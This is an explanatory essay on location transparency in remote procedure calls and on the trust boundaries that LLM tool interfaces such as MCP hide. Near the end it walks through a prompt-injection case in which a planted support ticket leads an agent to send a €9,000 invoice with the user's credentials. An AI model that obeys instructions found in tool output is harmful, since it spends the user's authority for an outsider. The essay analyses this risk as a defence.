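# Location transparency and hidden trust boundaries in language model tool interfaces

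## How can a remote tool look like a local function?

A programming interface has location transparency when it lets a program call a function in the same way whether the function is local or remote. "Transparent" here means that the location is hidden from the caller. Designers of distributed systems have used location transparency for more than forty years to spare programmers the details of networks, and some of their colleagues have objected to it for nearly as long. It matters again because of language model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools that read a file, query a database or send an email. Many of these tools belong to other people, but the agent presents them to the model in much the same form as functions in its own code.

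### Local calls and remote calls

A function, or procedure, is a named piece of code that takes arguments and returns a result. In a local call, the program puts the arguments where the function will read them, jumps to the function's first instruction, and resumes where it left off once the function finishes. The caller and the function run in the same process and share its memory, so if the machine loses power during the call, both stop.

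A remote procedure call (RPC) runs code in another process or on another machine, but the programmer writes it like an ordinary function call. The standard account, *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984), describes a system that Birrell and Nelson built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. When a program in that system calls a procedure whose code is on a server, the call goes to a stub, a small local procedure that accepts the same arguments. The stub packs the arguments into one or more packets, and a communications library sends these across the network, resending them if necessary. On the server, a second stub unpacks the arguments and makes a normal local call to the real procedure. The result comes back by the same route, and the calling process waits until it arrives. A program called Lupine generated both stubs from a list of the procedures with the types of their arguments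 and results, so the programmer wrote no detailed communication code.

Birrell and Nelson made it a design principle that remote calls should behave as much like local ones as possible. They even left out time limits, because local calls have none. They also observed that if someone moved the caller and the procedure onto one machine and removed the stubs, the program would still work. Remote calls were slower, however. A simple local call on their computers took under 10 microseconds, while just exchanging packets over their faster Ethernet took at least 120 on average. They recognized that timing and the independent failure of components remained difficulties, and the programmer still had to deal with any failure that the system reported.

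A remote call can hide a trust boundary as well as distance. A trust boundary is the line where data or control passes between components that act on the authority of different people or organisations, called principals. Birrell and Nelson's system ran on Xerox's internal research network, so a typical call went between machines in the same organisation. A tool call today may well go to a different company.

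### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces text, and another program, called the host, has to turn that text into action. The host runs the model, holds the user's permissions and passes on tool calls.

The host first sends the model the conversation and a list of tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the arguments the tool accepts and their types. All of this becomes text in the model's context, which the model reads before it writes anything. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template, which consists of a sentence announcing that tools are available, formatting instructions, the definitions, and then any instructions from the developer. OpenAI does much the same. According to its *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training, and the developer pays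 for them as input.

To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, then stops. The host reads the request, runs the corresponding code, and sends the model the conversation so far and the result. The model may then request another tool or answer the user. The host repeats this cycle until the model makes no more requests.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude receives a tool's schema and result, but never its implementation. The same page tells developers that "the primary axis along which tools differ is where the code runs". Developers need to know this because it determines who must execute the call. Yet Anthropic's basic definition of a developer's own tool consists of a name, a description, a schema and optional example inputs, with no field for where the code runs or who runs it.

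In Birrell and Nelson's account of RPC, the programmer who wrote a local-looking call also wrote the step that connected the program to a particular remote service, and so knew what service the call would reach. With a language model, by contrast, a user or developer connects the tool, perhaps months in advance, and the model later writes the call from the tool's definition alone.

### The Model Context Protocol

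In the simplest arrangement, one developer writes both a tool's definition and the code behind it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a host obtain both from someone else. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes it as an open standard that the company created. The project now belongs to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software libraries more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year, and that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers.

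The protocol has three roles. A tool server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application already described, and it creates an internal component called a client for each server. Each client communicates only with its own server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent, authorisation and security policy. The full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. The same document states that servers "can be local processes or remote services".

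Two standard transports carry the messages. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies the first, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess (a second program on the same machine) and the two exchange lines of text through the subprocess's standard input and output. The other, Streamable HTTP, sends each message as a web request to the server's address. The choice affects how a client cancels a request and how a connection ends, but not what the messages mean. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), "Protocol semantics are identical on every transport."

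The messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for writing remote procedure calls as structured text, so MCP is a form of RPC by construction. Two requests do most of the work. With `tools/list` the client asks a server for its tools, and the server replies with their definitions. With `tools/call` the client asks the server to run one of them. Without the version and capability details that accompany every request, a call following the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* looks like this:

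```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_invoice",
    "arguments": { "customer": "Harlow Ltd", "amount_eur": 1200 }
  }
}
```

The body of this message is the same whether the client writes it to a subprocess or posts it to a server on another continent. Either way, the reply contains a list of content items, usually text, and a flag that is set if the tool failed.

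The official programming libraries extend this uniformity. In the Python library, a developer creates a client object by giving it one of four things: a web address, a command that starts a subprocess, a ready-made transport, or, for tests, a server object within the same program. Everything else that Model Context Protocol's *The Client* covers is "identical across all four", including the methods for listing and calling tools. This is location transparency in the strict sense. The test option also does what Birrell and Nelson had imagined, since it brings caller and server into one process and the program still works.

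In the last step, the host passes the tool definitions to the model. A server's reply to `tools/list` may contain more than the model needs, such as icons, a display title, an output schema, and tool annotations, which are the server's own statements about how a tool behaves. Model Context Protocol's *Build your first client* notes that the name, description and input schema match the definition that model providers expect one for one. Tutorial code from the Model Context Protocol project copies only these three fields.

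### Three tools in one form

Consider an agent on the laptop of someone who runs a small software business. The user asks it to bill a customer, Harlow Ltd, for last month's support work. The agent has three tools. It uses `read_file` to find the hourly rate in the contract, `search_tickets` to find the support requests that the work covered, and `send_invoice` to bill the customer. The first tool is part of the host's own code. The second comes from a package that a third party published, and it runs on the laptop, where it searches a stored copy of the tickets. The third runs on the server of another company, which provides a billing service. The model receives these definitions:

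```json
[
  {
    "name": "read_file",
    "description": "Read a text file and return its contents.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["path"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "search_tickets",
    "description": "Search support tickets and return the matches.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
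      "required": ["query"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "send_invoice",
    "description": "Send an invoice to a customer.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "customer": { "type": "string" },
        "amount_eur": { "type": "number" }
      },
      "required": ["customer", "amount_eur"]
    }
  }
]
```

Real descriptions tend to be longer, and Anthropic recommends at least three or four sentences. A description may mention the company behind a tool or the machine it runs on, but the format does not require it. A capable model can guess that sending an invoice involves a system elsewhere, because it knows what invoices are. It is harder to guess where `search_tickets` runs, because the name would suit a script on the laptop and an online help desk equally well.

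Behind the definitions the three tools differ in nearly everything that someone responsible for the laptop would ask about:

| | `read_file` | `search_tickets` | `send_invoice` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The laptop, inside the host's process | The laptop, in a separate process | Another company's server |
| Operator | The user, running the host maker's code | The user, running a third party's code | The billing company |
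| Credentials | The host's own permissions | The permissions of the user's account, plus any keys in the server's settings | A token for the user's billing account, and the company's own control of its systems |
| Ways of failing | The file is missing or unreadable; the tool stops if the host stops | The process fails to start, crashes or hangs while the host keeps running | The connection drops, the token expires, the server is down, or the reply gets lost after the invoice has gone out |
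| Who can change the code | The host's maker, with an update | The package's author, with a new version | The billing company, at any time, with no change on the laptop |

A trust boundary separates the host from `search_tickets`, in the middle column, as well as from `send_invoice`. The boundary around `search_tickets` is easy to miss because the ticket package runs on the user's own laptop, and the operating system treats it like any other program of the user's. The Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers gives an example configuration that starts a file server with `npx -y` followed by the name of a package. The `-y` confirms the installation without asking the user. The server then runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. The same is true of a package that only claims to search tickets. Unless the command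 names a particular version, a fresh installation also brings in whatever the author published last.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user typically gives a local server its keys through environment variables, which are settings a program inherits when it starts, while the host sends a remote server its token in the header of each web request. Anthropic's developer documentation also lists the states Claude Code can report for a server, including "pending", "failed" and "needs-auth", which a function in the host's own code would not need.

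"Local" also depends on where the host is. OpenAI offers three ways to connect an MCP server to agents that run on its service. OpenAI's service can make the web connection, the environment of the user's session can make it, or the server can run as a subprocess within that environment. With the first option, a call to `send_invoice` would travel from OpenAI to the billing company without passing through the laptop.

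The host has each server's location when it connects, because someone had to configure the server and the configuration shows where it runs. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's instructions, a web address means a remote server and a launch command means one on the user's machine. The host leaves this information out when it later reduces each tool to a name, a description and a schema.

Hosts differ in how much information they lose, so some remote tools look more like local functions than others. Some tools stand out because the model was trained on them. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing text files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. With other tools, the model may not receive the full definition at first. By default, Claude Code withholds the definitions of MCP tools until the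 model searches for them, and OpenAI offers a similar feature.

The most common difference is in the name. MCP expects tool names to be unique only within a single server, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification advises hosts that combine servers to tell such tools apart, for instance with a prefix. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, prefixes every MCP tool's name with `mcp_` and truncates the result to 64 characters, according to Zuplo's *Gemini CLI*. Claude Code also includes the name the user gave the server when registering it. If the user had named the two servers "tickets" and "billing", the model would see `mcp__tickets__search_tickets` and `mcp__billing__send_invoice`, next to a plain `read_file`. It could work out from these names that only `read_file` belongs to the host, but not that one of the other tools runs on the laptop under the user's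 own account and the other at a different company, because Claude Code uses the same pattern for both.

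## Why did distributed-systems researchers reject transparent remote calls?

### The case for hiding the network

Remote calls were designed to look like local ones because distributed programs were too hard to write. Birrell and Nelson's colleagues at Xerox had powerful workstations and a large network, but only a small group of communication experts could build programs that ran across several machines. Even experienced systems researchers struggled with the existing tools. Birrell and Nelson hoped that if communicating were almost as easy as calling a local procedure, more people would build distributed applications and experiment with them.

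They chose procedure calls because these were the main way to transfer control and data in Mesa, the dominant language at their laboratory. They thought message passing would have raised much the same problems and led to much the same solutions.

The abstract of *Remote Procedure Calls* (Lampson, 1981) lists transmission errors, concurrency and partial failures as complications to hide from programmers. In a partial failure, one component fails while others keep running, so the caller may not know whether the work was done. Lampson expected that if remote calls had the same semantics as ordinary ones, programmers could write applications without worrying about most of these problems.

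Birrell and Nelson's system did not make remote calls fully transparent. The system guaranteed that when a remote call returned, the server had run the procedure exactly once. It gave every call an identifier with a sequence number, so if the caller's machine resent a packet, the server could compare its number with the last one from that caller and discard the duplicate. But if the server crashed or the network failed, the caller received an exception, and the procedure had run either once or not at all. The system did not report which, or whether the server or the network was at fault.

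### Early objections

The dispute is older than that system. In the mid-1970s, the designers of the National Software Works, a project to make independent computers work together, proposed a Procedure Call Protocol for programs on different machines. Schantz (1975) replied in RFC 684, *A Commentary on Procedure Calling as a Network Protocol*, one of the numbered memos in which network engineers debated designs. Schantz accepted that the protocol could probably support anything a programmer needed, but worried more about the habits it would encourage.

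One objection was that transparent remote calls hide how much work they involve. A local procedure call often takes a single machine instruction, while a remote one takes far more work. Schantz thought it unwise to blur the two, and expected that doing so would also make local calls less efficient. Sending a message always involves the operating system, and programmers already expect it to use considerable resources, so local and remote messages differ less than local and remote calls do.

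Schantz also thought that procedure calls misrepresent how computers on a network relate to each other. The machines are autonomous and have agreed to cooperate, but a procedure call suggests a master process that forces another to execute code. Under the proposed protocol, one process could even change another's environment without the other's participation. Schantz asked how a service could stop a malicious user from connecting to it and introducing it to so many other processes that its tables overflowed. With a protocol of requests and replies, each process would control its own data and error recovery. Programmers would also be more aware that they were joining separate things and needed to program defensively.

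Supporters of remote calls acknowledged that they were slower than local ones. Meiklejohn's history of the dispute, *Remote Procedure Call* (2016), quotes RFC 707, a 1976 memo that compared remote calls to virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the machine physically has but makes it run slowly if the programmer is careless. According to the memo, remote calls would be a great convenience, but programmers would have to stay alert to their abuse.

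In the late 1980s Andrew Tanenbaum and Robbert van Renesse proposed a test of whether programmers could do without that alertness. Meiklejohn quotes it at length. One programmer writes a main program and another writes the procedures it calls, both assuming that everything will run on a single computer. They test and document the code, then quit their jobs and leave the country. Management then has to run the main program on one machine and each procedure on a different one, connected by automatically generated stubs. If remote calls are transparent, the program should still work.

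Tanenbaum and van Renesse expected many problems with transparent remote calls, including how to pass a pointer, which is the address of some data in the caller's memory. On the other machine, that address doesn't refer to the same data. The stub could copy the data as well, but if the data is part of a long chain of linked records, the stub may have to copy the whole chain and rebuild it at the same addresses. The server could instead send a message back to the caller every time it used the pointer, but the compiler would then have to treat remote pointers differently from local ones, so the call would no longer be transparent.

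Crashes cause a different problem when an operation is not idempotent, meaning that repeating it with the same arguments has a further effect. Suppose a server adds a sum to an account and crashes before it can reply. The client's stub times out and resends the request, and the restarted server may add the sum again. Birrell and Nelson had guarded against this duplicate by having a restart invalidate the client's connection to the server, but the client then got the exception that left it uncertain whether the call had run. According to Tanenbaum and van Renesse, no protocol can remove that uncertainty for both sides if the network may lose messages, because the last acknowledgement can always be lost, however many are sent.

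The two-programmer test is a fair measure of Lampson's ambition but a harsh one for Birrell and Nelson, who had told programmers to handle reported failures and whose stub generator rejected arguments that depended on shared memory. Tanenbaum and van Renesse answered such compromises by arguing that once programmers must know which calls are remote, a mechanism explicitly designed for remote access may serve them better than a partly transparent one.

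Some critics of RPC thought this analysis did not go deep enough. Day (2018), in *Re-Reading Tanenbaum's Critique of RPC 30 Years Later*, argued that a procedure makes sense only within a programming language, which supplies rules for variable scope and argument passing, and with an operating system to support it. Remote calls had neither a distributed language nor a distributed operating system. In Day's view, many of the faults Tanenbaum listed followed from this, and a true remote procedure call, with a distributed language behind it, might still be worth investigating.

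### Four differences

The best-known critique is *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), by Jim Waldo, Geoff Wyant, Ann Wollrath and Sam Kendall, engineers at Sun Microsystems. It addressed systems that had extended remote calls from procedures to objects, which combine data with the operations on it. In CORBA, an industry standard of the time, a programmer wrote the same code to use an object whether it was in the same program or on another continent.

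Enthusiasts for transparent remote calls expected to write an application without considering where its objects would run. They would then speed it up by moving objects between machines, and only at the end test it against broken networks and crashed computers. Waldo and colleagues rejected the underlying assumption that a program's correctness does not depend on where its objects are. They thought the industry repeated this mistake about every ten years by making network communication resemble the programming style then in fashion, first messages in the 1970s, then procedure calls in the 1980s and objects in the 1990s. The share of distributed applications hardly grew, they wrote, because getting data on and off the network had never been the hard part.

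Waldo and colleagues argued that distributed computing is hard because local and remote calls differ in four ways. The most obvious is latency, the time a call takes. In 1994 a remote call took between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times as long as a local one, and they expected the ratio to stay the same or get worse. A design that ignores this difference may require so many messages between machines that it can never run fast enough. Those who wanted to treat local and remote objects alike could answer that hardware would improve, and that monitoring tools would show which objects communicated often and belonged on the same machine. Waldo and colleagues wrote that if latency were the only difference, reasonable people could disagree about whether to hide it.

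Memory access raises the problem of pointers again. The researchers thought a system could in principle hide this difference too, but only if it did so completely. It could simulate one large memory across all the machines, or it could use a language in which programs never handle raw addresses, only values and references that the system manages. The second option requires programmers to learn a new style, so it loses some of the promised familiarity. The worst outcome is a system that presents local and remote access as the same but still allows ordinary pointers, because programmers will eventually send one to a machine where it is invalid.

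Partial failure differs in kind from latency and memory access, which concern speed and addressing and which better engineering beneath the program might handle. When part of a local program fails, either everything stops together or the operating system can detect what happened. Across a network, no common authority can determine which component failed and inform the others. A caller that receives no reply cannot tell whether the link broke or the machine crashed, or how much of the work the other side completed. Software on the caller's machine cannot find this out while the other side is unreachable, so Waldo and colleagues doubted that hiding the difference between local and remote calls was even logically possible.

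Waldo and colleagues made a similar but much shorter argument about concurrency, where several callers use the same object at once. Remote objects must handle simultaneous calls in an order that no one controls. Local programs with several threads (parallel lines of execution) also have to handle simultaneous calls, but Waldo and colleagues argued that the programmer of such a program has complete control over their order when it matters. This may overstate how much control programmers have in practice. Their stronger argument is that all the threads run on one operating system, which can help to synchronise them and to recover after a failure, and a distributed system has no equivalent.

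### The price of a single model

A designer can still give local and remote calls the same form, but Waldo and colleagues found drawbacks in both ways of doing so. Designing every interface as if calls were local leaves programs unable to handle partial failures reliably, while designing every interface for remote calls makes local ones needlessly complex.

If a designer treats every object as local, programs are easy to write, but their interfaces provide no way to handle partial failure. These failures still occur, and because no code handles them, the system is unpredictable and fragile.

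Alternatively, the designer can treat every object as remote, so that every operation allows for lost replies, simultaneous callers and components that disappear partway through. This produces sound distributed programs, but it adds unnecessary guarantees to objects that will never leave the machine. It also requires either disciplined programmers or a language that forces them to consider every failure. Local programming becomes as hard as distributed programming, which defeats the unified model's purpose of making distributed programming easier. Waldo and colleagues predicted that programmers would be reluctant to adopt such a model.

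They recommended keeping the difference between local and remote objects visible. The definition of a class of objects should specify whether programs will use them locally or remotely, and the interfaces of remote objects should include operations for recovering from partial failure. An object needed for both uses should become two objects with different interfaces, which might share an implementation. Wollrath and Waldo soon tried out these views as co-designers of Java's system for remote calls, which marks remote methods in the code.

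### Why a better queue does not help

Waldo and colleagues imagined a programmer whose application puts jobs on a queue for another application to take and carry out. They used this example to answer a possible defense of transparency, that reliability is a matter of quality, so a buyer who wants a robust system can choose robust components without changing the interface between them.

The application keeps crashing because its calls to the queue time out, so the programmer changes it to retry each call until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but now the other application performs some jobs two, three or four times. On some of the calls that timed out, the queue had stored the job but the reply was lost, so each retry added another copy.

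The programmer demands that the vendor make the queue remove duplicates. The vendor cannot, because the queue receives only the job's contents, and two identical records may be one job sent twice or two jobs that happen to be alike. The caller has to supply the missing information, for which the operation needs another argument:

```text
enqueue(record)                  # a retry looks like a new job
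enqueue(request_id, record)      # a retry carries the same identifier
```

The queue could then discard a record whose identifier it had already received. But in the story the interface is an industry standard that neither the programmer nor the vendor can change, so the fault remains however well the vendor builds the queue.

Birrell and Nelson's call identifiers would not have caught these duplicates either. The identifiers let a server discard duplicate packets that the communications library resent within a single call. A program that repeats a failed call makes a new call with a new sequence number, so the server would not recognize it as a duplicate.

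Some RPC systems rely on the people who write the procedures to make repeated calls safe. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* covers a family of RPC software, originally from Sun, that guarantees that a procedure runs at least once, so procedures should be idempotent. This works for many operations, but another example from Waldo and colleagues shows that idempotence is not always enough. A client asks a server to remove a name from a directory. The server does so, but the connection breaks before the client finds out. Another client then adds the same name again. The first client reconnects, repeats its request and deletes the new entry. Repeating the removal would have been harmless if no other client had acted in between. Waldo and colleagues concluded that the directory's interface would need an operation for locking it.

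These researchers therefore thought that much of a system's robustness has to be built into its interfaces. For every operation, a designer should ask what happens if a client repeats it with the same arguments, and what the client needs to get the intended result.

### The network file system

Waldo and colleagues used their own company's most successful distributed product, Sun's Network File System (NFS), as a real example. NFS lets programs use files on another machine through the same operations as local files, such as open, read, write and close. Before NFS, an error from one of these operations meant something rare, like a full disk or a disk crash, and many programs made little allowance for it. With NFS, the file server could routinely be unavailable, but the interface stayed the same.

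System administrators had two ways to deal with an unavailable server. With a soft mount, the operation returned an error after a while, and programs not written to handle such errors could easily corrupt their files. Adjusting the time limits and the number of retries did not prevent this, and by 1994 administrators seldom used soft mounts except for read-only files. With a hard mount, the program waited until the server came back. This protected the files, but a single crashed server could freeze many workstations, including some with no apparent connection to it. Hard mounts nevertheless became almost universal.

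Waldo and colleagues blamed the interface for both outcomes, since its designers had assumed a local disk. They argued from their experience as engineers and gave no failure counts or comparison with another design. They also called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet produced, which complicates their argument. They attributed its success to the fact that organisations used it among fairly small numbers of machines in one place, under a system administrator who could notice a failure and get the system working again. The administrator supplied the central authority that a distributed system otherwise lacks.

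### Separate processes on one machine

Waldo and colleagues made an exception for programs that run in separate processes on the same machine, which they called a middle ground. A call between processes takes longer than an ordinary local call, and the processes do not share memory in the usual way. But a single operating system manages both and can detect when one of them stops, so partial failure and the uncertainty it brings are avoidable, and the programming model can stay much closer to that of local calls. The separation also lets developers replace one process without disturbing the others.

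An MCP server that a host launches as a subprocess falls in this middle ground with respect to failure. The host can detect that the server has crashed, but if the server was waiting for a remote service at the time, the host may not know whether that service completed the request. Sharing an operating system also doesn't make whoever wrote the server trustworthy, and Waldo and colleagues did not include trust among their four differences.

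### RPC after the critique

Programmers kept using remote procedure calls, which Meiklejohn still counted in 2016 among the most widely used ways to write distributed applications. Newer frameworks, though, hid less of the network. Google's gRPC still generates the code that packs and sends the arguments, but it lets the caller set a deadline for each call. If the deadline passes, the call ends with the error DEADLINE_EXCEEDED. gRPC's blog tells developers to always set a deadline.

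gRPC only partly abandons Birrell and Nelson's decision to have no time limits. It sets no deadline by default, and its documentation warns that a client may end up waiting "effectively forever", much like a program with a hard-mounted file. Newton-King, in Microsoft's guide to gRPC, likewise tells developers to configure deadlines because none is set by default. Choosing a deadline takes some knowledge of the service. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Spanner deadline exceeded errors* advises users of the Spanner database to set a deadline equal to the longest time a response would still be useful. With a shorter deadline, an occasional slow request fails unnecessarily. If a client sets a long deadline but cancels early and tries again, the abandoned attempts add to the database's load.

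Meiklejohn compared frameworks like gRPC to soft mounts, because every caller again has to handle a range of network errors. The comparison is apt, but the programs that had trouble with soft mounts were written before those errors existed. A developer who uses gRPC knows from the start that the call is remote and may fail, which is what Waldo and colleagues wanted. A deadline still only limits how long the caller waits. When it passes, the caller may not know whether the server did the work, so an operation that is unsafe to repeat still needs something like a request identifier.

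### Service Weaver

Google later returned to transparent placement. *Introducing Service Weaver* (2023) announced an open-source framework that could run an application in a single process on a laptop or across machines in the cloud, with the same behaviour and no code changes. The developer divided the program into components that called one another's methods. The framework used ordinary local calls when two components shared a process and remote calls when they did not.

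*Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues, 2023) describes problems with the common practice of splitting a large application into microservices, small programs that developers release separately and that communicate over a network. Developers fix the network boundaries early, then write code around them that makes them hard to move. Different versions of the services also have to work together. The paper cites a study of more than 100 catastrophic failures in eight widely used systems, which attributed two-thirds of them to interactions between versions. It proposes that developers write one program and release it all at once, while software automatically decides where each component runs. This is a serious argument against visible boundaries, because programmers have to maintain any boundary they can see in the code.

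Their prototype reduced latency by up to 15 times and cost by up to 9 times. Demirbas (2023), in a blog review that shares the paper's title, reported that the test application had about 10,000 lines of code, split into 11 microservices, and needed 78 processor cores to handle 10,000 requests a second. Service Weaver needed 28 cores with every component still separate, and 9 with all of them in one process. According to the review, the paper credited most of the gain to dropping the version information and field numbers that separately released services need in their messages. Demirbas doubted that such a small application should have been distributed at all, and complained that the paper did not cite Waldo and colleagues or address their arguments.

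Service Weaver, the framework that developers could download, was less transparent than the paper's sample code. In the paper, a method that greets the user returns only text, so it cannot report a network failure. Service Weaver's documentation required every component method to return an error value as its last result. If a remote call failed, the caller received a special type of error, and the method might have run partly, fully or several times. Repeated runs were possible because the framework automatically retried failed calls unless the developer had marked the method as unsafe to retry. The documentation advised developers to assume that every call between components used the network, wherever the components ran. A developer who found this too burdensome could require two components to share a process, but could then no longer run them separately.

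Service Weaver had thus taken the second of the two courses that Waldo and colleagues described, treating everything as remote. They had predicted that this would put programmers off, and few did adopt it. Its maintainers moved the project into maintenance mode on 5 December 2024, and GitHub shows the repository as archived on 4 March 2026. In the closing announcement, the maintainers wrote that the framework saw little direct use because adoption "required rewriting large parts of existing applications". They did not mention partial failure, and almost any new framework requires some rewriting. Some of the work probably did come from the rules that made components movable, such as the compulsory error results and the ban on arguments that the framework could not send across a network. The project's end is therefore weak evidence for the prediction, and no evidence that applications built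 with the framework were unreliable.

Service Weaver also applied transparency within narrow limits. All components belonged to one program, and the framework ensured they ran at the same version. Its documentation suggested that a team might combine all the services it controlled into a single application. Calls to another team's services would still go to separate programs with their own versions and release schedules.

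## Is a distant component the same as an untrusted one?

One organisation controlled all the components of a Service Weaver application, even if they ran on many machines. By contrast, the billing company behind `send_invoice` has its own staff, interests and release schedule. The four differences that Waldo and colleagues described distinguish local calls from remote ones, but they do not distinguish a team's own remote component from one that another organisation runs.

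Waldo and colleagues came closest to the question of trust when they defined their terms. They wrote that a caller in distributed computing knows nothing about the recipient of its call except that the recipient supports a particular interface, and they gave the recipient's hardware and programming language as examples of what the caller does not know. The caller may know just as little about who operates the recipient and what that person wants, but the components in the paper's examples fail only by accident.

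### How trust entered the discussion

Engineers at Sun, where Waldo and colleagues worked, also had a less formal list that did touch on trust, called the "fallacies of distributed computing". According to the introduction in ibiblio's *The Eight Fallacies of Distributed Computing*, nearly everyone makes these eight assumptions when first building a distributed application: the network is reliable, it is secure, it is homogeneous, it has no latency, its bandwidth is unlimited, its transport cost is zero, its layout never changes, and it has one administrator.

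Accounts of the list's history differ. APNIC's *21 years and counting of 'eight fallacies of distributed computing'* credits the first four, including "the network is secure", to Bill Joy and Tom Lyon, and the next three to L. Peter Deutsch. In SE Radio's 2021 interview *L. Peter Deutsch on the Fallacies of Distributed Computing*, Deutsch recalled adding four and presenting the whole list at Sun between late 1991 and early 1993. If he is right, trust was a topic at Sun before Waldo and colleagues left it out of their note.

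The assumption that there is one administrator is about the people at the other end of the connection. In *Fallacies of Distributed Computing Explained*, Rotem-Gal-Oz points out that when an application uses another company's service, the developer doesn't control that company's administrators, who may have their own agendas. They may restrict what the application can do, or upgrade the service so that it no longer works with the application. Rotem-Gal-Oz once had to rework a web application because it needed more permissions than the hosting service allowed.

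Deutsch remembered that most networking in the early 1990s took place inside technology organisations and research centres, within well-established trust boundaries. Consumers and criminals arrived later. In the interview Deutsch endorsed a ninth fallacy, that "the party that you're communicating with is trustworthy", and described it as an expansion of the one about security. The ninth fallacy calls for different defences, however, because encryption can keep outsiders from reading or altering a message in transit but does not change the message's effect on the recipient.

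Pat Helland's *Data on the Outside versus Data on the Inside* (2005) uses trust to define where one component ends and another begins. The paper is about services, which are programs that communicate only by messages. An outsider cannot read or change a service's data directly and can only send it one of a fixed set of messages, which the service's code decides how to answer. Helland's example is a bank's cash machine, which offers withdrawals and deposits but no direct access to the bank's database.

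Two-phase commit, a procedure in which several databases make a change together or not at all, requires much more trust than this. Each database locks the records involved until a coordinator decides, so a slow coordinator keeps everyone else from using them. Helland defined services as applications that do not trust each other enough to take part in this procedure. His definition does not depend on distance, so two databases on different continents may belong to one service if their owners accept the risk.

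Helland's fixed set of messages protects a service from its callers. An agent also needs protection from the tools it calls, because whatever they return goes into the model's context.

*Concurrency Among Strangers* (Miller, Tribble and Shapiro, 2005) offers more exact terms. The paper describes E, a programming language for components that may be malicious as well as unreliable, and uses the word "rely" in preference to "trust". A program relies on a component if the program's correctness depends on the component's, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust the component. A component's authority is the set of effects it could cause. A program protects itself against a component if it stays correct whatever the component does with that authority.

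A program that relies on an object on another machine also relies on that machine, which could make the object do anything the object has the authority to do. On a single machine, an operating system normally runs every program with the full authority of the user who started it, so any of them can corrupt files that the others need. Such programs, which Miller and colleagues call "mutually reliant", cannot usefully protect themselves against one another.

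Their remedy, the principle of least authority, is to give each component the authority its job requires and little more. In their example, an account manager publishes a bank balance to a spreadsheet and a finance application through a shared object. At first, any program that can read the balance can also set it, so the finance application could publish a false balance and the spreadsheet would display it. Miller and colleagues split the object into one for reading and one for setting. The account manager keeps the one for setting, so there is no longer any need to consider what the other programs might do with it.

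### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even if its author is honest and its code does what the author intended. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also made the compiler collect statistics about which language features people used and store them in a file called STAT in the same directory. They gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX so that it could write to STAT.

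SYSX also contained BILL, the file that held the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The compiler then overwrote the billing information.

Hardy considered several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could instead refuse to write to BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the staff would have to change the compiler whenever they added another. The code that wrote the output had been correct at first and became wrong only when the staff granted the licence.

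In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging output and its own licence for the statistics, but it could not specify which to use when it requested a file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two. The staff soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities, and that things other than files also required authority.

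Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file, so they could not direct the compiler to write there.

An agent with a user's credentials can be confused in much the same way. Suppose an outsider files a support ticket containing an instruction to invoice a company called Northgate for €9,000. The user asks the agent to bill Harlow Ltd, and the agent calls `search_tickets`, which returns the outsider's ticket among the real ones. The model may follow the instruction in the ticket instead of treating it as data, which is called prompt injection. If it does, the host calls `send_invoice` with the user's token. The token is valid, so the billing company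 sends the invoice, even though the outsider has no authority over the account.

At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler caused the damage by using the compiler's own permissions. Here, an outsider misuses the authority of the person who runs the agent. The agent is also harder to fix, because the model reads the user's request and the outsider's ticket as parts of one text. The compiler received the file name as a separate argument, so it could at least identify what the user had typed.

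Capabilities would still help. If the host let the agent invoice only Harlow during this task, the ticket could not lead to an invoice for Northgate. But a different ticket might lead the model to bill Harlow the wrong amount, since the agent must be allowed to bill Harlow to do the task.

A tool server can also become a confused deputy if it holds access to another service on behalf of its users. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password. Of these, 81 connected to another platform or service through delegated access. An attacker who tricks such a server into using a victim's access may reach the victim's account without touching the victim's computer.

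### Four combinations of distance and trust

Hardy's compiler did its damage on a single computer, so a trust problem does not require a network, and a network does not always create one. A component is near if it runs on the user's machine and far if it runs elsewhere. It is the user's own if the user controls it or if it comes from someone the user already relies on completely, such as the host's maker, and foreign otherwise.

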